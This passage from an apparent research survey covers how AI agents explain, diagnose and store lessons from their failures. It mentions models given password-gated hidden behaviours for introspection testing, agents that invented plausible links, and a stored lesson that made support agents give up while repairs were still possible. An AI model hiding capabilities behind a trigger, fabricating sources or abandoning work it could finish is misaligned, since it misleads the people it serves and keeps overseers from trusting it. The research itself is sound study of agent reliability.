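Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a partial solution. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior, with a penalty for departing from that behavior on ordinary questions. Its behavior still shifted somewhat, but its explanations shifted too. When the old and new behavior required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behavior 79 percent of the time on questions with hints, 82 percent on moral judgments and 63 percent on refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behavior better.

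The explanations also stayed mostly accurate when other training changed the model's answers. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explanations, and it still correctly predicted in 90.5 percent of cases how removing a hint would affect its answer. Why this works is less clear. In one experiment, the effect appeared only when at least 70 percent of the training explanations were true of the model's current behavior. But it also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model whose explanations initially matched Qwen's on only 53 percent of questions, although accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent.

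Guo and colleagues also looked for signs that the explanation draws on the same computation as the answer. When they altered the model's internal activations, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Eftekharizadeh's experiments show why such evidence needs careful controls. In one model, altering the internal direction that represented the expert's choice changed the explanation, but altering a direction fitted to scrambled labels had 61 to 76 percent as much effect.

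The bigger limitation for diagnosis is that these questions only require the model to say whether a particular hint mattered, whereas a model diagnosing its own failure has to come up with the cause itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) comes closer to testing that ability. Its researchers gave many copies of a model different known behaviors, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They then trained a single add-on to make each copy state its behavior in words, and tested the add-on on copies left out of that training.

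A model can also learn a method long before it can describe it. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about features such as price and noise. The training data showed the right choices but not the preferences. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its description of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything. Smaller Qwen models given the same training learned to choose almost as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately. A developer who has just retrained a model should therefore be especially wary of its account of the new method.

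### How accurate an account needs to be

A developer usually doesn't need a true account of the model's internal mechanism to choose a remedy. Suppose the model says that it used the formula for area on the pond problem. If so, it should answer 28.3 meters for a pond 6 meters across, instead of the correct 18.8. If it does, the developer should replace the formula, regardless of how the model multiplies numbers internally.

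A model's account of its method has to predict something that other explanations don't. "I carried the 1" predicts 95 for 36 + 59, but so does any other correct way of adding. Bie and colleagues found a pattern in carry errors that can help a developer choose which sums to check, although it gives no information about what happens inside the model.

The mechanism matters more when a developer wants to change it directly or rely on the model in situations unlike those tested. Carrying works for numbers of any length, while a method that combines a rough estimate with a last digit might work for two-digit numbers and fail for longer ones. A developer who tested only two-digit sums could not tell the two methods apart from the results.

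Some parts of an account also deserve more trust than others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that people can accurately report what they considered and still be wrong about why they reached a conclusion. A developer can use the record of the run to check the refund agent's report that it used the policy it opened at step 5, but not its report that it trusted the policy because the file looked official.

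Even an unreliable account can save some testing. Suppose, as in the invented class of pupils, that the chance of a faulty method is 30 percent at first and 80 percent after one wrong answer to a trigger problem. Suppose also that the model blames its method after 60 percent of the failures that the method caused and after 20 percent of the others. If it blames its method, the chance rises from 30 percent to

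(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56.

One wrong answer to a trigger problem then raises the chance that the method is at fault to about 92 percent, which passes a 90 percent threshold after one test instead of two. But if the model's account attributes errors to its method equally often whatever the cause, the account leaves the chance at 30 percent, however convincing it sounds.

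## Carrying a lesson from one failure to new tasks

A language model with fixed weights keeps nothing from a failed run, however well it diagnosed the failure. To use the diagnosis on a new task, a system has to store it as text and add it to the prompt.

Suppose a web agent has to find a museum's opening hours. The search results list an old page above the current one, and the agent opens the old page and reports the wrong hours. A model then reads the record of the run, reflects on what went wrong, and writes a lesson, such as "compare the dates of the pages", which the system stores. When a similar task comes up later, the system retrieves the lesson and puts it in the prompt, and the agent should then compare the dates.

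Reflexion (2023) used stored reflections to guide further attempts. ExpeL (2024) compared failed runs with successful ones to derive rules for other tasks. Newer systems also maintain their stored lessons. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores each lesson with a description of the situation it suits, then retrieves the lessons whose descriptions best match the new task. The system deletes lessons that it retrieves often but that rarely contribute to a success. With this memory, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 25 percent of the tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, up from 15 percent without it.

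That memory drew on both successful and failed runs, but storing lessons from every new run often worked worse than storing lessons from successes only. Cao and colleagues suspect that a single failed run gives too little context to diagnose the failure accurately, so their system keeps a lesson from a new failure only if the agent then succeeds on a retry. Some useless lessons will still be kept, because agents often succeed on a retry by chance.

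### Repairing old failures without solving new tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn from failure alone in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. For each model, they collected tasks that it had failed in all three attempts, and the agent worked through these one after another. It started with no lessons and could learn only from failed runs. It saw what happened during a run, including error messages, but never the grader's verdict or the right answer.

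They compared three ways of keeping lessons:

- ReasoningBank adds separate notes to a memory and retrieves the relevant ones for each task.
- SkillOpt revises one document of instructions, and accepts a revision only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks.
- Evo-Harness changes the harness, the software around the model, which supplies guidance on planning, using tools and checking results. It reviews lessons in batches and sorts them into general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task.

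The study covered ten models and four environments: household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), customer service (τ²-Bench), working websites (WebArena) and a simulated shop (WebShop). After each update, the agent retried the failed tasks that had led to that update. At intervals, it also attempted a fixed set of new tasks with its lessons frozen.

On the websites, 3.5 to 15.4 percent of the retries succeeded, depending on the model and site. The next table shows results on new tasks for six of the configurations. The shop figures are average scores, which include partial credit.

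| Environment | Model and form of lesson | Before any lessons | After the last lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-style forum | Qwen3.5-4B, memory | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Reddit-style forum | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, memory | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| Shop administration site | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, memory | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol, harness | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| WebShop | GLM-5.1, skill document | 27.4% | 27.7% |
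| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B, skill document | 21.6% | 32.2% |

Single rows are noisy. For example, the forum test had 27 new tasks, each attempted once, so the fall from 55.6 to 48.1 percent is a difference of two tasks. Most configurations in both environments gained little or nothing, which is stronger evidence than any single row, and the improvement in the last row was an exception. More experience did not help either. Three models went through 800 household tasks they had previously failed and showed no lasting improvement on new ones.

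Even the repairs may be partly luck. An agent with a 10 percent chance of solving a task will fail it four times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and many of the retry success rates are near 10 percent.

People seem to learn more steadily than AI agents from repeated attempts, at least in games. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) found that human players shifted fairly consistently from moves with an immediate benefit to moves that were better in the long run. The gains of agents that kept lessons were often noisy and short-lived.

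### How a failure becomes a faulty lesson

To find out why the lessons transferred so poorly, Zhao and colleagues had annotators compare a sample of them with the runs they came from and check for four faults. A lesson could have several. These are the shares of lessons with each fault in the household tasks.

| Model and form of lesson | False success | Misattributed cause | Distortion | Harmful guidance |
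|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, memory | 41% | 47% | 33% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, skill document | 44% | 40% | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, harness | 30% | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, harness | 21% | 31% | 26% | 24% |

A lesson is a false success if it recommends something that contributed to the failure. One agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and kept searching until it ran out of steps. In its lesson, the agent praised the search as systematic and advised future agents to finish one type of container before starting another.

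A reflection misattributes the cause of a failure when it blames the wrong thing or misses the real problem. One agent had to open the category "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" but stopped at "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" because it seemed close enough. Its lesson was to confirm the current category from the labels on the page, but it had already read those labels correctly, and its error was accepting a near match.

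Distortion happens when a correct observation is recorded without the conditions under which it applies. In the simulated shop, an agent must click "Back to Search" before it can start a new search from a page of results. One reflection included this rule correctly, but the stored lesson was to go back whenever the agent was on a results page, which would prevent it from ever opening a product.

Guidance is harmful when it turns a bad judgment into an instruction. The lesson written after one failed support call was to hand the customer over to a human if three explanations of a phone setting had not worked. Two later agents followed it and gave up while repairs were still available. In one of these calls, the agent had caused the confusion by telling the customer to look for menu items that were actually names of internal diagnostic tools. Nobody reran the calls without the lesson, so they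 might have failed anyway.

The form of the lesson made some difference. For Qwen3.5-27B, 28 to 30 percent of harness updates contained a false success, depending on the environment, compared with 34 to 44 percent of memory and skill updates. The rates of other faults did not differ as consistently. SkillOpt's results on new tasks fluctuated less than the other methods', probably because it tests each revision before accepting it, but they did not improve much.

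In five configurations, Zhao and colleagues removed the faulty lessons and kept only those that people had verified as correct. The agents then repaired slightly more of their old failures, but in four of the five configurations they did no better on new tasks than with no lessons. Many of the correct lessons applied only to particular steps and conditions of the original task.

### Lessons that are too narrow or too broad

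The museum agent could also write a lesson that is too narrow, such as "In task 14, click the second link." That lesson fixes task 14, at least until the links change, but doesn't help with any other task. "Always check every link" is too broad, because it also applies to the many tasks where the first link is clearly the right one. A more useful lesson would be "If several pages give the hours, use the most recent."

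Whether the agent needs a lesson depends on the kind of mistake it made. If it habitually opens the first link in a list, it made a method error, and the lesson about dates can replace the habit. If it normally compares the dates but misread one this time, its procedure was sound. An agent that treats this slip as a method error has no faulty rule to correct, so it will probably add a precaution instead. Because a misreading can happen on any page, nothing in the run shows how to limit the precaution, and it can become a rule as broad as "Always check every link."

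In an invented example, the agent misreads a date in 2 tasks out of 100. Checking every link, as the lesson requires, prevents both errors, but in 10 other tasks the list is so long that the agent runs out of steps. It therefore fails eight more tasks than before, for the same reason that correcting every miss made Deming's marbles land farther from the target.

Lessons that are too broad seem to be common. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, tried out 380 candidate lessons before storing any. They rejected 101 that had helped enough on similar tasks, and these failed on 23 percent of the tasks designed to expose overgeneralization, compared with 1 percent for the 104 lessons they accepted. In an earlier experiment, they found that narrowing the conditions of a harmful lesson could often remove the harm and keep the benefit. (A later section covers how to measure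 scope.)

Another way to limit a lesson is to control when the agent sees it. *Sentry* (2026) reports that always keeping lessons about failures in the prompt did more harm on tasks where the failure was absent than good on tasks where it occurred. The same lessons worked better when the agent saw them only after the system had diagnosed that failure during the run. This particularly suits lessons about slips, since a warning about misreading dates is useful only on tasks that involve dates.

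Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchTrace* that overly specific lessons can hurt performance. They showed agents a recorded failure, then placed them just before the point where the same type of failure had occurred in another run. In text adventure games, every memory method scored below an agent with no memory when the only experience provided was a failure from a different subtask. The agents sometimes avoided the earlier mistake, but they applied its lesson too rigidly.

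*BenchTrace* also found that, for errors confined to a single step, agents avoided a repeat 48.5 percent of the time when the model had noticed, located and diagnosed the earlier failure correctly, and 37.3 percent otherwise. The published figures imply a rate of only about 21 percent when the model had found the right step but misdiagnosed the error, so a confident but wrong lesson about the right step can apparently be worse than a vague one. The diagnosis may not explain the whole difference, because some failures may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid. The models tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, are also old.

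### Lessons from successes and from failures

Zhao and colleagues also relaxed their conditions to see what would help agents learn. Agents did slightly better on new tasks when they were shown the grader's verdict, and also when they could return to a failed task to investigate. Learning from successful runs helped much more. They conclude that an agent can see a whole working procedure in a successful run, but only what went wrong in a failed one.

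That comparison favors the successes, though. The successful runs came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failures from tasks it had failed in all three. Lessons from easier tasks may transfer better simply because more of the new tasks resemble those tasks.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compares the two kinds of lesson more fairly by drawing both from the same kinds of task. Because failed runs can contain steps worth repeating and successful runs can contain mistakes, the system looks for both in every run and keeps them in separate lists of up to ten lessons. GPT-5.5 had to find the right tools among hundreds and use them to answer multi-part requests. The averages cover 720 tasks per condition.

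| Lessons in the prompt | Needed tools found | Relevant tool calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures made the agent search more widely, and lessons from successes made it work more efficiently. The agent's final answers were better with any of the three sets of lessons than with none, but did not differ significantly between the sets. One request asked for a fact about the number 42, links to learning resources and an example of the word "excellent" in use. Without lessons, the agent made a single broad search, found only a dictionary and invented plausible links. With both kinds of lesson, it searched for each part separately and found tools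 for all three.

Such lessons may have carried over to other subjects because breaking a request into parts is a general method. Lessons from one simulated user's tasks raised the share of correct answers on a very different user's tasks from 72 to 75 percent. Lessons from the second user's own tasks raised it to 78 percent.

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that lessons from failures helped most on search tasks, where they ruled out poor strategies, while lessons from successes helped most when the agent had to carry out a sequence of actions. Lessons from failures can therefore transfer to new tasks, despite the results of Zhao and colleagues. Their agents faced harder conditions, since they had only repeatedly failed tasks to learn from and often did not know what had gone wrong. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, a wrong tool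 call produced an immediate error message, which made the cause much easier to find.

### Keeping the run behind the lesson

An agent usually receives a lesson without the run it came from, so it cannot check the lesson. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. The model GPT-5.6 Sol judged the cause of each failure.

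| Judged cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was valid but did not apply to the task | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| The agent followed one lesson when a better one was available | 28 |
| No link to any lesson | 171 |

In one household task, an agent was given the lesson that the task ends once an object sits beside a lit lamp. The run that the lesson was drawn from contradicted it, but the agent couldn't see that run and failed the task.

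Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary and the complete record of the run it came from. The agent starts with all the lessons and can open the records as files. It is prompted to open them when an action fails, or when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run.

Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 percent without memory, 87.0 percent with the lessons alone and 90.2 percent with WikiTrace. The researchers also counted how often the agent failed a task that it usually solved without memory. This happened in 6.5 percent of cases with the lessons alone, 4.5 percent with WikiTrace and 9.7 percent when the agent was run again without memory. A new failure after adding a lesson is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the lesson.

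Opening the record helped most when an action had failed, an observation had blocked the agent's plan or the agent doubted a lesson. In those cases, it scored 10.4 points higher than the agent with the lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong. WikiTrace also reduced the harm from lessons based only on failed runs. In a crafting game, such lessons made the agent fail 9.3 percent of the tasks it usually solved, and access to the records lowered this to 7.1 percent.

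Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the records, but the prompts also differed. Only WikiTrace's prompt included instructions on when to question a lesson. Even in runs where the WikiTrace agent never opened a record, it did better than the agent with the lessons alone, and it reported using 19 to 28 percent fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may therefore come from those instructions, which take almost no effort to add.

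### Failures that return after a lesson

A lesson that corrects a method error should keep that error from happening again. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeated failures while an agent worked through 500 financial problems and added lessons as it went. The agent failed 142 problems, and 115 of those failures (81 percent) resembled at least one later failure.

To measure resemblance, they took the model's written description of each error and its diagnosis, and converted the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

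cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two failures counted as related if their similarity was above 0.8.

Similar descriptions are weak evidence that the failures had a common cause. The method compares what a small model wrote about its errors, and a model that attributes every failure to a misread formula will write similar descriptions whatever went wrong. Two accurate descriptions can also be alike because both problems concern profit margins. Even descriptions of two unrelated slips in division may be similar.

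Most failures also had many later ones to match, from 141 for the first failure down to none for the last. If any two unrelated failures passed the threshold 4 percent of the time by coincidence, about 82 percent of the failures would still match at least one later failure. Such coincidences can't explain the 17 failures that each matched at least 20 later ones, so the failures do form clusters, but the clusters could as easily reflect similar topics as similar causes.

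The count also doesn't show that the lessons failed, because the researchers did not report how many related failures the same agent would have had on these problems without lessons. If it would have had twice as many, the lessons were working well. Running the sequence again with an empty list of lessons would give that comparison. Testing the agent on trigger problems for a suspected faulty method would show whether it still used that method after the lesson.

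Adding more lessons is a poor response to repeated failures. In another run, the agent could add lessons but never change or remove them. After 1,000 training steps, it had 919 lessons totaling about 147,000 tokens. Its accuracy on a financial labeling task peaked at 57 percent after 150 steps and ended at 7 percent. By then, 72 percent of its responses contained no answer that the grader could extract, apparently because the lessons made the task instructions hard to pick out.

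Nguyen and colleagues then let the system revise, merge and delete lessons, and showed the reflecting model up to five related failures, confirmed against the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 70.0 to 80.5 percent on the financial problems and from 53.6 to 59.7 percent on the labeling task, compared with an agent that could only add lessons. Each result comes from one training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But seeing several failures together gives the model a chance to notice whether the same procedure went wrong each time, which a single failure can't show.

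## Training models to diagnose and learn from failure

Developers can train a model to write more useful lessons. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, with one learning step inside another. In the inner step, a model reads the records of some failed runs and writes a lesson. In the outer step, an agent uses the lesson on other tasks from the same family, such as finding the opening hours of other museums. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it writes more lessons like the ones that helped.

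The objective is to choose the weights that maximize the average, over many families and many new tasks, of

(success on a new task with the lesson) − (success on that task without it).

A model that decides no lesson is needed scores zero, which is better than writing a harmful one.

This objective rewards a model for telling method errors from slips, even though neither term appears in it. Under the earlier rule, changing a method is worthwhile only if the chance that it is faulty is above a threshold set by the possible gain and harm. A well-trained model should therefore propose a change only when that chance is above the threshold, so it has to judge from the records how likely the method is to be at fault.

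Scoring a lesson by retrying the failed task takes less compute, but it favors fixes specific to that task over general ones. Here are invented success rates for the museum agent, which habitually opens the first link.

| Lesson | Retry of the failed task | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "In task 14, click the second link." | 100% | 50% |
| "Always check every link." | 95% | 45% |
| "If several pages give the hours, use the most recent." | 90% | 80% |
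| No lesson | 10% | 50% |

The retry ranks the only lesson that helps on new tasks below one that is useless there and one that does harm. A retry is even less informative after a slip, because the agent would probably have succeeded the second time anyway. Almost any lesson then gets a full score, including a needless precaution whose drawbacks appear only on other tasks.

### A trained reflector

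Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, came close to this objective. They used two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy, the actor, attempts a batch of three or five tasks, once each. The other, the reflector, reads the complete records of these attempts, including which succeeded, and rewrites the actor's instructions. The actor then attempts a new batch, and the cycle repeats ten times. Training changes only the reflector's weights.

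The training reward comes from retrying the same tasks. The reflector writes eight candidate sets of instructions, the actor replays the same batch of tasks with each, and training favors the candidates that score above the average of the eight. This discourages task-specific patches, because each set of instructions has to serve the whole batch and the reflector is prompted to write instructions that will help on future tasks. The reflector could still write one patch per task, so the important test is whether it does better on kinds of task that were absent from its training.

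Shalev and colleagues trained one pair of reflectors on household tasks in ALFWorld and another pair on small grid-world games from the MiniHack collection. They tested each on other types of task from the same collection. For instance, one ALFWorld reflector had never seen a task that involved cooling something and had to work out from the actor's failures that the fridge mattered. The table gives success rates, rounded to whole percentages.

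| New type of task | Starting instructions | Untrained, batches of 3 | Trained, batches of 3 | Untrained, batches of 5 | Trained, batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it away | 13% | 42% | 49% | 39% | 48% |
| Put away two objects | 28% | 35% | 43% | 28% | 41% |
| Cross a dark room | 35% | 48% | 52% | 43% | 48% |
| Read an item | 29% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 40% |
| Put on an item | 25% | 27% | 30% | 23% | 34% |
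| Zap an item | 10% | 19% | 14% | 23% | 28% |

The trained reflector did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the zapping task, the hardest one, with batches of three. A small batch of hard tasks may contain no successes to learn from. Small batches also hamper training, because the reflector learns nothing when all eight of its candidates score zero. Results varied considerably between runs, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single comparison.

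The gain over the starting instructions is less certain. Each reflector's score is the best of ten sets of instructions on a fixed set of tasks, and picking the highest of ten noisy scores raises the result even if the instructions are no better. When the actor had to put on an item, the starting instructions averaged 25 percent, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If that variation is due to chance, the best of ten tries with the same instructions would average about 33 percent, which is more than the untrained reflector reached and about the same as the better trained one. Comparing trained and untrained reflectors is fairer, since both had ten tries.

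The reflector trained on grid-world games had mixed results on household tasks. With batches of five, it beat the untrained reflector on four of six task types. On heating an object and putting it away, it raised the success rate from 22 to 41 percent. With batches of three, it did worse than the untrained reflector on all six.

The lessons that Shalev and colleagues quote mostly describe what a task requires of the actor, such as picking up an item and reading it. These lessons supply a missing method or correct a faulty one. The experiment doesn't show whether training made the reflector better at leaving the instructions unchanged after a slip.

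### Rewarding recovery

In that setup, one copy of the model acts and another diagnoses. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to do both. The model attempts a task, then writes a diagnosis that gives the root cause, a suggested improvement and the step where the trouble began. It restarts from that step with the diagnosis in its prompt. If the retry scores higher than the original attempt, the diagnosis becomes a training example for the model to imitate. The corrected steps also go into training, with the diagnosis removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to act correctly without it.

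Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in a failed run the same penalty, so a slip at the last step counts against the sound plan that came before it. Shi and colleagues avoid this by updating the model only on what it wrote from the diagnosed step onward. Without this restriction, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on ALFWorld fell only slightly, from 92.8 to 91.4 percent. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the same model scored 72.0 percent. The gap was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 94.8 percent with the full method and 93.3 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

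The model got better at locating its errors during training. Shi and colleagues labeled the point of failure in 100 failed ALFWorld runs, using human judgment and another model. At training step 100, 57 percent of the larger model's diagnoses were within one step of the labeled point in the run. By training step 400, 76 percent were.

A successful retry is still weak evidence for a diagnosis. At step 400, 85 percent of retries succeeded when the model had located the error correctly, and so did 43 percent when it had not. Among all successful retries, the share that began from the wrong place is therefore

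(0.24 × 0.43) / (0.24 × 0.43 + 0.76 × 0.85) ≈ 0.14.

If those rates hold throughout the training data, about one in seven diagnoses the model learns to imitate identifies the wrong step. Others may identify the right step but the wrong cause. Some retries would also have succeeded without a diagnosis, as many of Canale and Soulis's placebo runs did.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, reward completed tasks and don't ask the agent for a diagnosis. They built 557 simulated services in which tools sometimes return errors, and had nine models attempt tasks in them. Another model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote reusable recovery rules for each service. The researchers then used the rules to generate training examples of three kinds:

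- The agent restarts just before its first wrong action and continues with the rule in its prompt.
- It starts the whole task again with the rule, for failures that came from a bad initial plan.
- A simulated user corrects it partway through, and it continues from there.

The researchers kept only examples that ended in success and deleted the rule from the prompt before training. In a later stage, the agent practiced with faulty tools and earned a reward for completing the task. Training also made the agent more likely to take the actions that the same model favored when it had the recovery rules in its prompt.

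Agent-Reflex raised Qwen3-8B's average on five tool-use benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6 percent. On a version of one benchmark with unreliable tools and users, the full method scored 45.9 percent. The score fell to 41.3 percent without the restarts before the first wrong action, and to 42.4 percent without the fresh starts.

Resuming near the error suits a local slip, and starting again suits a faulty plan, so the data roughly capture the distinction between slips and method errors. But the agent only sees examples of both remedies and is rewarded for finishing the task. It never has to state which remedy a failure needs. R³L's reward depends at least partly on a written diagnosis, which a developer can read and check.

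### Practice aimed at a recurring cause

A diagnosis can also determine what a model practices next. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents DiagEvo, a system in which one model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions and another, the solver, learns to answer them. There is no answer key, so the solver answers each question 12 times and its most common answer becomes the label.

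The system keeps a question only if the most common answer gets between 25 and 75 percent of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up. It also saves one solution that reached that answer. The solver then attempts the question eight more times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the label. When an attempt doesn't match, a third model, the diagnostician, compares it with the saved solution, finds where the reasoning first differs, and describes the cause in general terms.

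In one case, the solver had to solve log₂(*x* − 1) + log₂(*x* − 5) = 3. Both solutions reached the candidate values 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3. The logarithms are defined only when *x* is greater than 5, which rules out the second value, but only the majority solution included this check. The diagnostician recorded the cause of the error as a failure to check candidate answers against the original restrictions.

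A memory stores each cause with a count of the failures assigned to it. New causes start as Active, and the challenger writes questions aimed at Active causes, favoring those with more failures. A cause becomes Mastered when the solver's most common answer averages at least 70 percent of the votes on questions aimed at that cause. Any new failure from that cause makes it Active again. The challenger often combines an Active cause with a Mastered one from the same area of skill, so that a question needs both.

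The system also decides how many questions to aim at known causes and how many to leave open. If *z* is the number of failures counted under Active causes, divided by the number of failures in the first round, the chance that the challenger writes an open question is

1 / (1 + 2*z*).

When *z* is 1, two-thirds of the questions target a known cause. When it falls to 0.5, half do, and the rest may expose new weaknesses.

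The targeted questions work much like trigger problems. One was to find the sum of the solutions to √(*x* + 6) = *x*. Squaring both sides gives 3 and −2, but −2 does not satisfy the original equation, so the correct answer is 3. A solver that skips this check answers 1, as the solver did in an early round before later answering 3. Over three rounds, its average agreement on questions aimed at this cause rose from 48 to 66 to 75 percent, and the cause became Mastered.

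The counts favor causes that recur across questions, so a one-off slip should get little attention. But, like resampling, they can't distinguish a faulty method from a recurring execution error. A solver that needs a calculator for long multiplications would just be given more long multiplications to practice.

DiagEvo raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 63.4 to 72.3 percent. R-Zero, an earlier self-play system without a memory of causes, reached 67.8 percent. The next table shows the effect of changing one part at a time.

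| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.3% |
| Majority answer needs no clear lead over the runner-up | 70.9% |
| Every question aimed at a known cause | 70.1% |
| Causes never become Mastered | 70.1% |
| No questions aimed at known causes | 69.5% |
| Challenger never trained | 68.5% |

Without any targeted questions, the solver still made about two-thirds of the full gain. Targeting added the remaining 2.8 points, but it is less clear that accurate diagnosis was responsible. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnostician with one of 235 billion parameters added only 1 point. None of the main ablations used deliberately wrong causes, so part of the benefit might come from the greater variety of questions that any list of topics would produce. The solver's average score peaked in the fifth round and fell to 71.4 percent by the seventh.

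### Errors that most samples share

DiagEvo is limited as a way of teaching models to learn from their own failures because the solver never diagnoses them. The diagnostician is a separate model with fixed weights, and only the challenger sees the memory of causes. Training makes the solver better at mathematics, but not necessarily at explaining why it went wrong.

The other, more serious limit, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge, is that an error most samples share can pass their filter. Suppose the solver answers 26 to 52 − 38 in eight of its 12 attempts and 14, the correct answer, in the other four. The wrong answer has two-thirds of the votes and twice as many as the correct one, so it becomes the label. Training then penalizes every attempt that answers 14, and the diagnostician searches the correct solution for a flaw. If all 12 attempts give 26, the system discards the question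 as too easy and counts the agreement as evidence that the solver has mastered whatever cause the question targeted.

Wrong labels were common in practice. Wei and colleagues tested the solver's majority answers on 200 questions whose answers people had checked. In a simpler version of the system, with no memory and no required lead over the runner-up, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 83 percent in the first round to 65 percent in the fifth. The full system did better, but a quarter of its majority answers were still wrong in the fifth round.

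The harm from wrong labels depends partly on whether the errors are random or follow one rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with correct working and once with an error. The errors were random in one version, while in the other a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type.

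Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution would exaggerate a model's preference for the truth. If half the solutions in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, a model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one 5 percent. The correct solution is more probable in every such comparison, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution's probability with the combined probability of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. By this measure, a model that copies frequencies gives 50 percent to the correct solution and 50 percent to the wrong ones together.

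When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59 percent to the correct solution. When the errors followed the single false rule, it assigned 49 percent, which was below half only because the wrong solutions were shorter. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters assigned the correct solution 55 to 57 percent against random errors and 49 to 51 percent against one rule. Models with fewer than 86 million parameters did not favor correct solutions on the main set of problems.

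One exception was a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 56 percent of the time. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it is still unclear which false rules a model resists. Krestnikov also withdraws the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that models resist a false rule more strongly the longer its description is.

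This evidence is indirect, because DiagEvo's solver starts as a trained model and learns from rewards, but it fits the concern about shared errors. A faulty method tends to produce wrong answers that agree with one another, and training on those answers may do little to move the model back toward the correct method. The problem gets worse as the error becomes more common. When Krestnikov's false rule accounted for 60 percent of the solutions, the models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent they preferred it in 90 percent. If most samples share a method error, a label chosen by majority gives the solver no correct version to learn from, so some outside check, such as running code or a small set of known answers, is necessary to expose the error.

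### Learning from corrected mistakes

Developers who know the right answers can show a model mistakes together with their corrections. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. They used computer-generated word problems in which one quantity depends on others, and kept the arithmetic easy. The most common mistake was to start computing a quantity before finding the ones it depends on. The training data included wrong steps of this kind, each followed immediately by its correction, roughly as if a pupil had written "no, that's wrong" and carried on.

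Models trained on solutions in which about half the steps had an error inserted before them still wrote mostly correct steps and corrected the occasional mistake. They solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Within a reasonable range, more errors in the training data led to higher accuracy.

Noticing an error was much easier to teach than correcting it. A model pretrained on error-free solutions needed only a very small adjustment to its weights to detect wrong steps with more than 99 percent accuracy. It could then go back to the end of the previous sentence and try again, which improved its results somewhat. But this only resamples a single step, so it depends on the next attempt being different. Teaching the same model to write corrections with similarly lightweight training brought no significant improvement, though retraining all of its weights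 on enough examples did work.

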